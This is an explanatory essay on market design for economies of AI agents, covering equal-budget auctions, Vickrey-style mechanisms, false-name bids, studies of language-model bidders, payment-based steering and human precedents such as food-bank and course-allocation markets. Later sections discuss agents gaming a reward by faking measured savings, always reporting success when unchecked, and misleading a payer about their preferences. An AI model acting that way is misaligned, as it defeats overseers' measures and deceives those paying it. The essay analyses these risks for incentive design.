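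The loser of the lottery will still envy the winner, so Budish replaces the envy test with a weaker standard. If one person envies another's bundle, removing a single item from that bundle must end the envy. Budish illustrates this in the paper's 2008 version with a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. If one person gets the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the other gets the small diamond and the pretty rock, the split meets the standard because removing the big diamond ends the envy. If the first person gets both diamonds, the split fails because the other would still envy the remaining diamond.

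Even with unequal budgets, supply and demand may not match exactly. Budish proves that there are always prices for which the mismatch is at most √(2*kM*)/2, where *k* is the number of items each person takes and *M* is the number of different goods. The mismatch is calculated by squaring the gap between supply and demand for each good, adding the squares, and taking the square root. For students who each choose 5 courses from 50, the limit is about 11, which could mean 11 seats too many or too few in one course, or 3 in each of 13 courses. The limit doesn't grow with the number of students, so a little spare capacity can cover the mismatch in a large market. In a large market, Budish's mechanism also gives people no reason to lie about their preferences.

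### What fairness costs

A fair division may produce less total value than an unfair one. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) measures this loss as a share of the highest total that any division could achieve. One of its motivating cases is air traffic control, where most proposals to greatly reduce delay costs remain unused because some airlines might lose out.

In the worked example, equal budgets produce a total of 45. The highest possible total is 50, with all the hours going to A and all the slots to B, so the price of fairness is 10%. A's fraud with the second account produces this same division, so an operator who judged the market by total value would count the fraud as an improvement.

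Bertsimas and colleagues study two standards of fairness. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off user as well off as possible. A division is proportionally fair if, under any other division, the users' percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less. When the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, as in the example, equal budgets produce the proportionally fair division. If all *n* users would get the same amount from having everything, the loss under proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*. This limit is about 9% for two users and 81% for a hundred. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) revisits these limits.

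These are worst cases, and a typical market may lose much less. But the condition about equal maximums matters for agents. If A's agent is twice as productive, A could get 100 from having everything and B only 30. Giving everything to A produces the highest total, 100, compared with 75 under equal budgets. The price of fairness is then 25%, far above the two-user limit. A wide capability gap therefore increases the value lost under equal budgets. All these figures assume that it makes sense to add A's value to B's.

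### Auctions that reward honest bids

Nothing so far specifies how an agent should bid, and in the example, B can gain by exaggerating. A second-price auction is the classic way to remove that incentive. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that an agent in such an auction can never do better than by bidding its true value, whatever the others bid.

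An agent's bid determines whether it wins, but the winner pays the highest rival bid rather than its own. Suppose a slot is worth 70 to an agent. If the highest rival bid is 50, the agent wins and pays 50 whether it bids 70 or 90, but a bid of 45 would lose a slot that was worth buying. If the highest rival bid is 80, a bid of 70 loses, and winning would mean paying 80 for something worth 70.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends this to several goods. Agents report what each combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer picks the division with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the loss it causes the others, which is the most they could have got without it minus what they get with it. An agent's gain is therefore its own value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount it can't influence. So the agent does best when the auctioneer maximises its true value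 plus the others' reports, which the auctioneer will do if the agent reports truthfully.

*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) notes that truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy in the generalised second-price auction, which sells several advertising slots at once. Suppose each visitor is worth 10 to an agent and its rivals bid 8 and 2 per visitor. A truthful bid of 10 wins the top slot, which brings 10 visitors at 8 each, for a gain of 20. The agent does better with a bid between 2 and 8, which wins the second slot and brings 9 visitors at 2 each, for a gain of 72.

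Equal budgets of agent currency create a more basic problem, because Vickrey's argument depends on unspent money being worth keeping. If credits expire after the auction, an agent that wants one slot should bid all 100, however much its user needs it. If every agent does this, the bids no longer show who needs the slot most. Budish finds a related mistake in systems that treat artificial money as if it were real. In his example, a student has 1,000 points and bids 700, 200, 50 and 50 on four courses, which turn out to cost 900, 250, 100 and 75. She could have afforded the first and third courses, but every price is above her bid, so she gets no courses and is left with 1,000 points that are worthless to her.

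Letting agents save their credits helps because it gives them a reason not to overpay. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) analyses repeated second-price auctions in data centres and shows that honest bidding is optimal in each round if a bid doesn't affect later prices. A large user could easily violate that condition, for instance by bidding up the price now to drain a rival's budget before the next round. Combining the Dworkin auction with the Vickrey auction therefore doesn't guarantee both equal purchasing power and honest bids.

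### False bidders and bidding rings

A bidder can manipulate a VCG auction by using a second account, even when nobody receives a starting budget. Suppose A values each of two slots at 40, while B values the pair at 100 and a single slot at nothing. If both bid honestly, B wins both slots and pays 80, the value A would have got from them.

Now A opens two accounts, and each bids 100 for one slot. The auctioneer sees bids of 200 in total and gives both slots to A's accounts. To set the first account's payment, the auctioneer compares what the others could have got without it with what they get now. Without it, they could have got 100, from either B's bid or the second account's. With it, they still get 100, all of it for the second account. The first account appears to take nothing from the others, so it pays nothing, and the same goes for the second. A gets both slots free, although B valued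 them more.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004) that no auction for combinations of goods can always be efficient and also leave bidders with no reason to bid under false names. A second-price auction for a single item is safe, because an extra bid from the same owner can only raise the price the owner pays. A market with many linked goods has to check identities or accept some inefficiency.

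Identity checks don't prevent collusion between real users. In the earlier example, a hotel room was worth 40 to one traveller, A, and 70 to another, B. Suppose the hotel now sells it by second-price auction and the next-highest bidder offers 10. If everyone bids honestly, B pays 40. But A can agree to stay out, so that B wins at 10 and gives A 15 in return. B then spends 25 instead of 40, A gains 15, and the hotel loses 30. A has no reason to break the deal, because B still bids 70 and A would have to pay at least that to win a room worth 40.

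B's payment to A is the same kind of side payment that made bargaining over the room look attractive when the market opened. Whether it counts as useful compensation or as a bidding ring depends largely on who loses from it. A ban on side payments would stop both. A minimum price is a milder remedy. If the hotel refuses bids below 35, the two agents can save only 5 between them. But the hotel can't set a good minimum without knowing roughly what the room is worth to travellers, which is what it hoped to learn from the auction.

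### The Agent Exchange

Tomašev and colleagues cite *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) as an early attempt to build the infrastructure for agent auctions. Its platform is modelled on the systems that sell online advertising. When someone opens a web page, those systems describe the visitor to many automated bidders, usually run a second-price auction, and deliver the winning advertisement within 100 milliseconds.

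In the Agent Exchange, one component turns a person's request into a task for agents. The exchange sends the task to "agent hubs", each of which coordinates a team of agents and submits a bid. Another component tracks what each agent can do and how well it has performed, and another manages shared data. In the paper's example, someone needs an urgent business trip to Beijing for no more than $3,000. A budget hub wins with a $950 flight and a $600 hotel. The other bids are a $1,200 flight and an $800-a-night hotel from a business-travel hub, and a $5,500 trip from a luxury hub.

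The hubs compete to serve the user, who pays in ordinary money, so someone with $6,000 to spend has more choice than someone with $3,000. Dworkin's auction instead gives everyone the same budget. The exchange could handle the bids in an equal-budget market, but somebody would still have to issue the budgets and make sure each person got only one.

Yang and colleagues also want to pay each agent in a team according to its contribution. They suggest the Shapley value, which averages how much an agent adds to the team over every order in which the members could join. Suppose two agents can do a job worth 100 together but none of it alone. Each gets 50. If one of them registers as two agents that each do an essential half of its work, the job now needs three agents and each gets 33.3, so the owner of the two collects 66.7. The Shapley value therefore doesn't prevent manipulation, as Yang and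 colleagues want, unless the platform can tell when one agent is posing as two.

### How language models bid

AI agents may not bid honestly even when doing so is their best strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four language models in second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. All four bid too low on average, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to the bidder, to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing a good purchase.

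Small errors of this kind cost the agent little. An agent that values an item at $30 but bids $24.70 loses out only if the highest rival bid falls between those two amounts. Against two honest rivals, this error reduces the agent's expected gain by about 8%, and bidding 50 cents too low reduces it by less than 0.1%. A second-price auction therefore protects users of weaker agents fairly well, at least from bidding errors.

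The models bid much more accurately when the auction was presented differently. In a clock auction, the price rises in steps and each agent only has to say whether to stay in. The winner still pays the price at which the last rival left, but this format cut Gemma's average error from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50. Keeping the sealed bids and adding a short explanation that a bid determines whether an agent wins, not what it pays, cut the average size of the errors across the models from $3.20 to $1.95, although this result is weaker after correcting for the number of prompts tried. Asking the models to think about their opponents made their bids worse.

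The reasons the models gave were a poor guide to how their bids changed. When one prompt told them to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but overall the bids barely improved. The short explanation did improve the bids, but none of the 600 plans the models wrote after reading it repeated its point. An overseer checking whether agents understand a market's rules should therefore look at their bids as well as their stated reasons.

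Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and found that more capable ones were already close to honest bidding. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in seven auction settings, with similar results. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly in line with theory when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. Most other models that made errors bid too low, whereas people tend to bid too high in these auctions. With current agents, simple bidding mistakes are probably a smaller threat to an equal-budget auction than false identities or differences in what agents can do with their purchases. But the auctions in both studies sold one item at a time, and an agent in a Dworkin auction would have to spread a fixed budget over many goods.

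The auction rules also affected when the models placed their bids. In a simulated marketplace like eBay, GPT-4o agents placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period if the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% if a late bid extended it. Human bidders likewise bid late more often on eBay, where auctions had a fixed end, than on early Amazon, where late bids extended them.

Capable bidders may find it harder to value a good that is worth about the same to everyone when nobody knows how much. Private datasets, which Tomašev and colleagues list among the things to auction, could be such goods. The agent that most overestimates a dataset's value is likely to win it and may pay more than it is worth, which economists call the winner's curse. For all five models that Shah and colleagues tested, the curse was worse when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid, as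 it is for people. A second-price rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It is no longer safe for an agent to bid its own estimate, and it has to bid lower because winning suggests the estimate was too high.

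## Steering a market by what it pays for

An auction with equal budgets determines who gets computing time, but not how they use it. Tomašev and colleagues want to influence its use too, through mission economies aimed at public goals such as cutting plastic pollution or preparing for pandemics. They take the idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should shape markets around large public missions.

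In such a market, a public body chooses a goal, finds a way to measure it, and offers agent currency for each verified unit of progress. For example, a city might pay 100 units for every megawatt-hour of heat that a school saves. Agents decide which schools to work on and how. A smart contract, a program that releases money when a set condition holds, pays them. Tomašev and colleagues conjecture that agents may be easier to coordinate this way than people, whose motives are more complicated.

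### Dividing the reward

Several agents may have contributed to one saving. Suppose Agent 1 gives a school a better heating schedule. Agent 1 used Agent 2's model of the building, Agent 2 used Agent 3's cleaned meter readings, and Agent 3 used Agent 4's weather records. The school deals only with Agent 1. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass back along the chain according to how useful each contribution was, so that agents have a reason to specialise in what they do best.

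Suppose the schedule earns 100 units. Agent 1 would have earned 40 alone, 60 with Agent 2's help, and 90 with help from Agents 2 and 3. An agent's work is useful only if every agent between it and the school takes part. The table shows three ways to calculate what each agent contributed.

| Method | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each adds, in order | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
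| What the chain loses without it | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 210 |
| Shapley value | 62.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The second method can't work as a payment rule, because it would pay out 210 units for a result worth 100. The Shapley value, which the Agent Exchange would use to pay its teams, always pays out exactly what the result is worth. In a chain like this one, it splits each gain equally among the agents the gain depends on. Agent 1 gets the first 40, Agents 1 and 2 get 10 each from the next 20, the first three agents get 10 each from the next 30, and all four get 2.5 each from the last 10.

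An agent may refuse to work for its Shapley value. If it costs Agent 3 20 units to clean the readings, it will accept a payment of 30 but not its Shapley value of 12.5, and without the cleaned readings the schedule earns only 60. Competition also changes the shares. If another agent offers identical readings, Agent 3's Shapley value falls from 12.5 to 3, even though its work is just as good.

A more basic difficulty is that the city observes only the 100. The 40, 60 and 90 describe schedules that nobody ran, so someone has to estimate them. The number of possible combinations of members also grows quickly, from 16 for a team of four to more than a million for a team of twenty. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that blockchains could help to assign credit, but a ledger can only show which agents used which others, not what would have happened otherwise. The agents could avoid the calculation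 by agreeing on prices in advance, as firms do with suppliers, but a supplier paid a fixed price gains nothing if the school saves more heat.

### Promises that cost nothing

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *K-Implementation* that a payer can sometimes change what agents do without spending anything. The payer can't change the rules of the game, forbid an action or fine anyone, but can make promises of payment that the agents believe.

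In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The payer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises agent 2 the same if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, agent 1 now does better on the fast provider and agent 2 does better on the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the payer owes nothing.

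The stag hunt, a standard game about trust, is closer to a mission because it rewards joint effort. If both hunters go after a stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes after a stag alone gets nothing.

| A hunter's choice | If the other hunts stag | If the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Stag, no promise | 4 | 0 |
| Stag, with a promise of 4 | 4 | 4 |

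Without a promise, a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag will hunt hare. If a payer promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag alone, stag becomes the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Both then hunt stag, so the payer never has to pay the 4.

A larger promise can encourage the hunters to collude. If the payer promises 6, one hunter can hunt stag alone and collect 6 while the other takes a hare worth 3. Together they get 9, more than the 8 from hunting stag together, so they can take turns and average 4.5 each. The promise therefore has to be more than 3, so that hunting stag alone beats hunting hare, but no more than 5, so that the hunters gain nothing by colluding. Each hunter is tempted to break a collusive deal when it is their turn to hunt hare, because they would get 4 by switching to stag. But if one owner runs both agents, only the total matters and the temptation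 disappears.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also give the general price of securing an outcome, which is the sum of the most each agent could gain by switching to another action while everyone else sticks to the target. The price is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by switching alone. Hunting stag together is an example. If both shopping platforms restrict AI agents, each could gain 1 by opening alone, so a payer would have to spend 2 in every round to keep both closed.

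Free promises therefore help when agents would cooperate if they trusted one another, but not when each would rather let the others do the work. Many missions, including cutting emissions, are at least partly of the second kind. Promising to pay one another doesn't always solve the problem either. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, cites a result that such promises fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player makes them separately. Its agents instead propose contracts and vote on them.

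The payer needs money to back its promise, even if the promise ends up costing nothing. With 1,000 pairs of hunters, it would owe 4,000 if one hunter in every pair switched to hare. Agents that doubted the payer could cover that amount would go back to hunting hare. The payer also has to be able to see what each agent hunted.

### Steering agents that learn

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that agents never choose an action when another is at least as good in every case and sometimes better. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume instead that agents learn from repeated play. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single best action. If it earned 2,900 over 1,000 rounds and could have earned 3,000 by always hunting hare, its regret is 100, or 0.1 per round. A no-regret learner's regret per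 round shrinks towards zero.

In games where each agent makes one choice per round, the payment to each agent has two parts. An agent that takes its target action gets a small bonus, α, plus a further payment if at least one other agent did not take its own target action. If the largest ordinary payoff is 1, the further payment is also 1. This further payment corresponds to the promise of 4 in the stag hunt. The bonus matters in games where the promise alone would leave an agent indifferent between the target action and another action.

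An agent now loses at least α each time it departs from the target, so an agent with total regret *R* can depart at most *R*/α times. The regret of typical learning algorithms grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, two agents would each have a regret of about 100 after 10,000 rounds. With a bonus of 0.1, each departs in at most 1,000 rounds (10%), and the payer spends at most about 0.2 per agent per round. Over 100 million rounds, a bonus of 0.01 keeps departures to 1% of rounds and spending to about 0.02 per agent per round.

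The average payment shrinks toward zero, but the total payment keeps growing, in this example from 2,000 to 2 million per agent. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in general. Learners can keep their regret low while staying with a bad outcome until the payer makes it unattractive, collecting the money, and returning to the bad outcome when the budget runs out.

The result also requires that the payer know the game, including what every agent wants, and that the target be an equilibrium. If the target requires agents to randomise, the payer also has to send them recommendations. In games with several moves, the payer may see only what happened, not what agents would have done if play had gone differently. In that case, no fixed cap on the payment per round works for every game, although a cap of 8 or less was enough for most of the small games in the experiments.

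*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the payer knows what agents want. The payer repeatedly lowers its payment for whatever an agent chooses and raises it for the alternatives. If the agent values action A at 0.3 more than action B, the average payment for B ends up 0.3 higher than the one for A, which reveals the preference. The payer can also keep paying indefinitely if the outcome is worth the cost, as the two platforms would require. But the number of rounds needed grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of combinations of actions. Ten agents with five options each have almost 10 million combinations, so a payer could learn the preferences of a small group this way but not of a large market.

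Yorulmaz and Başar's *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (November 2026) extended this to games with several moves, in which the payer sees only how each round turned out. The payer simultaneously learns the agents' preferences, works out the best equilibrium, and steers the agents towards it. In 20 simulated runs of a stag hunt, the agents soon learned to follow the payer's recommendations, but the recommendations took longer to settle on hunting stag together. The proof assumes that agents keep a separate memory for each situation the payer labels and learn well within each one. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

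The method also relies on promising very large payments. With two agents and 10,000 rounds, an agent that follows its recommendation while the other disobeys receives about 51, when the largest ordinary payoff is 1. The no-regret assumption rules out collusion over this money, because the agent that keeps disobeying would earn more by obeying. But two agents with the same owner might not satisfy that assumption, since the owner could tell one to disobey and collect the payment through the other. This kind of steering therefore depends on the same identity checks as the equal-budget auction.

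### Do language models respond to payment?

Language-model agents may not be no-regret learners, though *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that their regret per round often shrank in prediction problems and repeated games. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) cites later work in which models without special training struggled with even simple repeated decisions. The way an agent receives its history may also matter. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) compares agents that see only their own past actions with agents that also see everyone else's.

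*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that, under stated assumptions, reasoning agents eventually come close to an equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game. This isn't enough for steering, because everyone hunting hare is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt, and the payments are meant to get agents out of it.

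Offers of money may have no effect on the models themselves. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros. Promising payment for correct answers made no detectable difference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. Blind judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The judges preferred text written with a direct instruction to try hard over text written without one 76.8% of the time.

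These experiments measured effort, and a model that is already doing its best can't respond to a bonus. For example, in the study by Belotti and colleagues, every model already got every addition right. Steering instead requires an agent to choose the better-paid of two actions. An agent whose user has told it to maximise earnings might do that reliably even if payment never makes it work harder. Neither study tested this.

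Payments could also steer agents by influencing the people who receive the money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to model agents as maximising money, but acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with their providers. A provider that earns more from one kind of task can change its agents' instructions or give them more computing power. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found some support for the effect of added resources in 240 runs with two models. Incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect, but a policy that allocated resources to the agents raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. If payments mainly influence owners, a mission economy could still steer agents, but perhaps only as fast as owners notice and react, which would be too slow to correct a market that goes wrong within seconds.

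A payer that is still learning what agents want also risks being deceived. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cites work in which an agent deliberately misleads whoever is studying it. An agent that pretends to dislike a task may be paid more for it later. A no-regret learner can't pretend for long, but an agent that plans ahead might accept an early loss in return for the higher pay.

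### Meeting the measure and missing the goal

Even perfectly responsive agents could fail the mission, because they pursue the measure rather than the goal behind it. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The steering theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that the payer can see the actions or outcomes it cares about.

Suppose a real megawatt-hour of savings costs an agent 80 units to produce. For 10 units, the agent can instead have the school switch to portable gas heaters that the meter doesn't register. At a price of 100, the real saving earns a profit of 20 and the fake one earns 90. Raising the price to 200 doesn't help by itself, because both profits rise by 100, to 120 and 190.

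Inspections can help if inspectors refuse to pay for the fakes they catch. If an agent has time to produce either real savings or fakes, but not both, inspectors have to catch more than 70% of fakes at a price of 100 to make real savings the better choice. At a price of 200 they need to catch only 35%, because the agent loses more money when a claim is rejected. If the agent can do both, inspectors have to make faking unprofitable, which takes a detection rate of 90% at a price of 100 and 95% at a price of 200. The second case seems more realistic because software is easy to copy, and in that case a mission that pays more needs stricter inspection.

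Su points out that when a bonus depends on an agent's own report and nobody checks it, the agent earns the most by always reporting success. In Su's simulation, a system that combined checks with rewards for good performance cut the rate of gaming from 33% to 11.5%. But Su wrote the agents' responses to incentives into the simulator, so the result shows that the design is coherent, not that real models would behave this way.

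Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents might hack rewards or deceive their overseers. They reply that a mission is easier to specify than human values in general, and that a market lets overseers change the rewards quickly when something goes wrong. Both points seem right, but changing the rewards helps only after someone has noticed the gas heaters. Frequent changes also cause a problem, because an agent that has spent 80 units on insulation needs to know that the city will still pay for the saving next month.

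### Who sets the mission

Tomašev and colleagues summarise five objections to mission-oriented policy that Kirchherr and colleagues made in 2023 without AI in mind, and concede that in many areas such policy has yet to produce results.

Two of the objections concern the goal itself. Kirchherr and colleagues see a normativity bias, in which policymakers treat a contested goal as obviously good and reduce a complicated problem to a simple target. They also warn of unintended consequences, such as when an environmental mission holds back growth in poorer countries. An agent market could make both problems worse, since agents would pursue a badly chosen target faster than a ministry could. A partial remedy is to pay for several measures at once, so that agents on the heating mission lose money if classrooms get cold, but someone still has to decide how to weigh cold classrooms against megawatt-hours.

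The critics' other three objections concern who takes part: top-down governance, what they call stakeholder monotony, and "winner-picking", in which a policy favours particular industries or technologies. The agent version answers these better. If the city pays for heat saved, a small charity's agent that persuades teachers to close windows can earn as much per megawatt-hour as a large manufacturer's agent that sells heat pumps. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want missions to reward outcomes without prescribing solutions. But the choice of measure can bring winner-picking back. A city that pays only for savings it can verify within a month favours new thermostats over insulation that takes a year to install.

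Tomašev and colleagues say missions should be chosen through consensus and democratic processes, with public bodies and international institutions involved, but they don't describe a procedure. Without one, whoever funds the rewards would decide, and a wealthy company could set a supposedly public goal that served its own interests. One possibility, based on the equal budgets of the Dworkin auction, is to let each user assign some of their credits to the missions they support, which would give every user the same influence over the reward fund. This would still leave out people who suffer the side effects but don't use the market.

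### Things that perhaps shouldn't be for sale

Some philosophers would object to some of these markets even if the measure were perfect and everyone had chosen the mission together. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should be distributed by different principles. In his view, medical care should go to those who need it and public office to those who are qualified, so societies rightly block some exchanges, such as the sale of votes. Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), focuses on the conditions under which people trade. She calls a market "noxious" when it exploits people who are desperate or know too little about the deal, or when it causes extreme harm to individuals or society.

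An agent might give up its user's hospital appointment in exchange for agent currency. Satz would presumably ask whether the user understood the trade and could afford to refuse it. Equal budgets and a rule that users must approve such trades would partly meet her concerns, though a user who is poor outside the market might still feel pressed to sell. These measures would do little to satisfy Walzer, because the appointment would still go to whoever bid for it rather than to whoever was most ill.

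Tomašev and colleagues touch on this problem when they note that states help keep certain things from becoming commodities. A market's designers could do the same by writing code that blocks trades in some goods. But two agents can evade the block by disguising a trade as two gifts. One gives up an appointment today, and the other gives up a hotel room tomorrow. To catch them, an overseer would have to link the two gifts, which the design's privacy protections are meant to prevent.

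A mission could also create such a trade by accident. If a city paid agents to shorten hospital waiting lists, one of the cheapest ways might be to pay poorer patients to give up their places.

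## What human markets show about artificial money and machine speed

The proposals for agent markets assume that artificial money can divide goods fairly, that it will stay separate from ordinary money, and that a market can run at machine speed without crashing. People have tested all three assumptions in markets without AI agents. The results have been good for fairness, poor for separation and mixed for speed.

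### Food banks that bid with shares

Walzer would presumably want food for people who can't afford it to be distributed by need. Feeding America, a US charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, used a formula to allocate it until 2005. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) describes how the charity replaced the formula with a market that Prendergast helped design. The formula set each food bank's share by the poverty and population of its area, and the next truckload went to whichever food bank was furthest below its share. A pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of peanut butter. The formula also ignored what a food bank already had, so the charity once offered potatoes to one in Idaho whose warehouse was full of them. Even so, many food banks disliked the idea of a market, and one director told Prendergast that he ran a food bank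 because he was a socialist.

In the new system, food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares. They submit sealed bids twice a day, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. At midnight the system hands out all the shares spent that day, using a formula based on need. Budgets are therefore roughly equal per person in need, so a food bank that serves five times as many poor people gets about five times as many shares. A food bank can save its shares for as long as it likes but can't exchange them for dollars.

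The supply of food rose by about 100 million pounds, or 35%, in the year around the change. Some of this was food that food banks had obtained elsewhere and put up for sale. There was no comparison group, so the market may not have caused all of the increase, but half of it came within seven months. Prices also showed large differences in value that the old formula had missed. A pound of cereal sold for as much as 143 pounds of fresh produce, mostly because food banks already had plenty of produce from other donors.

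The size of the benefit is less certain. Prendergast estimates that better matching was worth about 260 million pounds of food a year, almost an extra pound for every pound the market allocated. Altmann, an Oxford economist who modelled the same bidding differently, estimates that the gain was equivalent to 17.1% more food. Both estimates depend on a model of what food banks wanted, since nobody has a record of what was on their shelves.

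The designers worried most about small food banks, some of which have only a couple of employees. They let these food banks borrow shares, bid jointly for a truck, or ask Feeding America to bid for them. They also set up a committee to hear complaints about unfair budgets. Small food banks borrowed heavily, but by the time of Prendergast's study the committee had never met, and food banks had delegated their bidding only to cover a director's holiday. A food bank with 10% more measured need received 10% more food under the old formula but 4.3% more under the market, because larger food banks bought better food or left shares unspent, which let smaller ones buy staples cheaply.

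This market avoids the problem of expiring credits, which give a bidder no reason to save them. Over a million pounds of food arrive each day, so a food bank that saves its shares can expect something worth buying soon. An agent market for computing time could have the same advantage. But Feeding America knows all its members, so none of them can open forty accounts, and they share a charitable purpose. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) shows the system still in use two decades later, when a Missouri food bank won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares. It also points out that a market can't create food that nobody has donated.

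### One program that shops for everyone

Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, offers a closer test of equal budgets. It has about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester, and since 2013 it has allocated places with a version of the mechanism Budish proposed in 2011. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. Each student rates courses from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract points for pairs of courses. A program then searches for prices that fill the courses without overfilling them, and buys each student the best schedule their budget allows.

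Second-year students each get 5,000 tokens, plus up to 80 more at random to break ties. First-year students get fewer. Tokens expire at the end of the semester, because students who could save them would have to decide how many to keep and might misreport what they want. The food banks have the opposite rule. Expiry works here because students don't bid, so they can't waste expiring tokens by bidding too much.

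The table compares the last year of Wharton's old system with the first year of Course Match.

| Measure | Old auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Students who rated the allocation as fair (6 or 7 out of 7) | 28% | 65% |
| Students satisfied with their schedule (6 or 7 out of 7) | 45% | 64% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, autumn | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with three or more of those courses, autumn | 5% | 0% |
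| Inequality in the value of second-years' schedules (Gini coefficient), autumn | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone's schedule is worth the same at market prices and 1 if one person has everything. It's an imperfect measure, since a student who loves unpopular courses can have a perfect schedule that costs nothing. The survey results may also slightly overstate the benefit of Course Match, because students' opinion of the old system had been falling for years and was at its lowest just before the change. But the spread of popular courses also improved, and that measure doesn't depend on students' opinions.

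The old system also auctioned courses for artificial money and gave students in the same year roughly equal budgets, so equal budgets alone didn't produce an allocation that students thought fair. The main difference is that students in the old auction had to guess prices and place their own bids, so some overpaid and others lost courses they could have afforded. In Course Match, one program buys for everybody after it knows the prices, so in effect every student has the same agent.

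This is a problem for the Dworkin auction, which looks more like Wharton's old auction than Course Match, though its bidders would be better and also more unequal. The operator could instead copy Course Match by collecting preferences from the agents and doing all the buying itself. A stronger agent would then help its user mainly by describing their preferences more accurately. But this method is slow. In one semester, Course Match's search ran on seven servers for 48 hours and solved about 4.5 billion small optimisation problems. Newer algorithms are much faster, but the method is still better suited to allocating computing time each month than to booking a hotel.

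### Local money

Tomašev and colleagues also draw on community currencies, for which the evidence is weaker. Michel and Hudon, who reviewed studies of these currencies in 2015, found social benefits such as stronger local ties more often than economic ones, largely because most schemes were small. Argentina's barter clubs did become large, with perhaps 2.5 million members around 2002 who paid one another in credits that the clubs printed. Some clubs issued too many credits, forgers added more, and confidence collapsed within months.

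A digital ledger would stop simple forgery, but the issuer could still create too much currency. A user who collects starting budgets under false names also increases the supply, much as a forger does. Feeding America limits the risk of oversupply by recycling the shares that food banks spend.

### Money that leaves the game

Online games have tested whether an artificial currency can stay separate from real money, and their operators usually wanted it to. In 2001 the economist Edward Castronova found that players of the fantasy game EverQuest were selling its currency for about one US cent per coin. The game's publisher opposed these sales and had got eBay to remove the listings, but the sales continued on other sites.

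A buyer pays a seller dollars on a website, and the seller then hands over the coins inside the game, so the game records only a gift. In a 2011 report for a World Bank programme, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated that businesses selling game money and related services to players earned about $3 billion in 2009. Much of the work was "gold farming", in which people in poorer countries played for long hours to earn currency to sell to players in richer ones.

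Jagex, the company behind RuneScape, closed this route around the start of 2008 by blocking trades in which one player gave away much more than they received. This made it hard to deliver coins bought elsewhere, but it also stopped players from giving generous presents to friends. Jagex restored free trade in 2011 after a vote by players.

An agent economy could hardly adopt the RuneScape rule, because when one agent pays another to give up a hotel room, the ledger shows a payment with nothing in return. Banning such payments would end the bargaining. But if the market allows them, one user can sell agent currency to another for dollars and disguise the transfer as payment for a concession that neither cared about.

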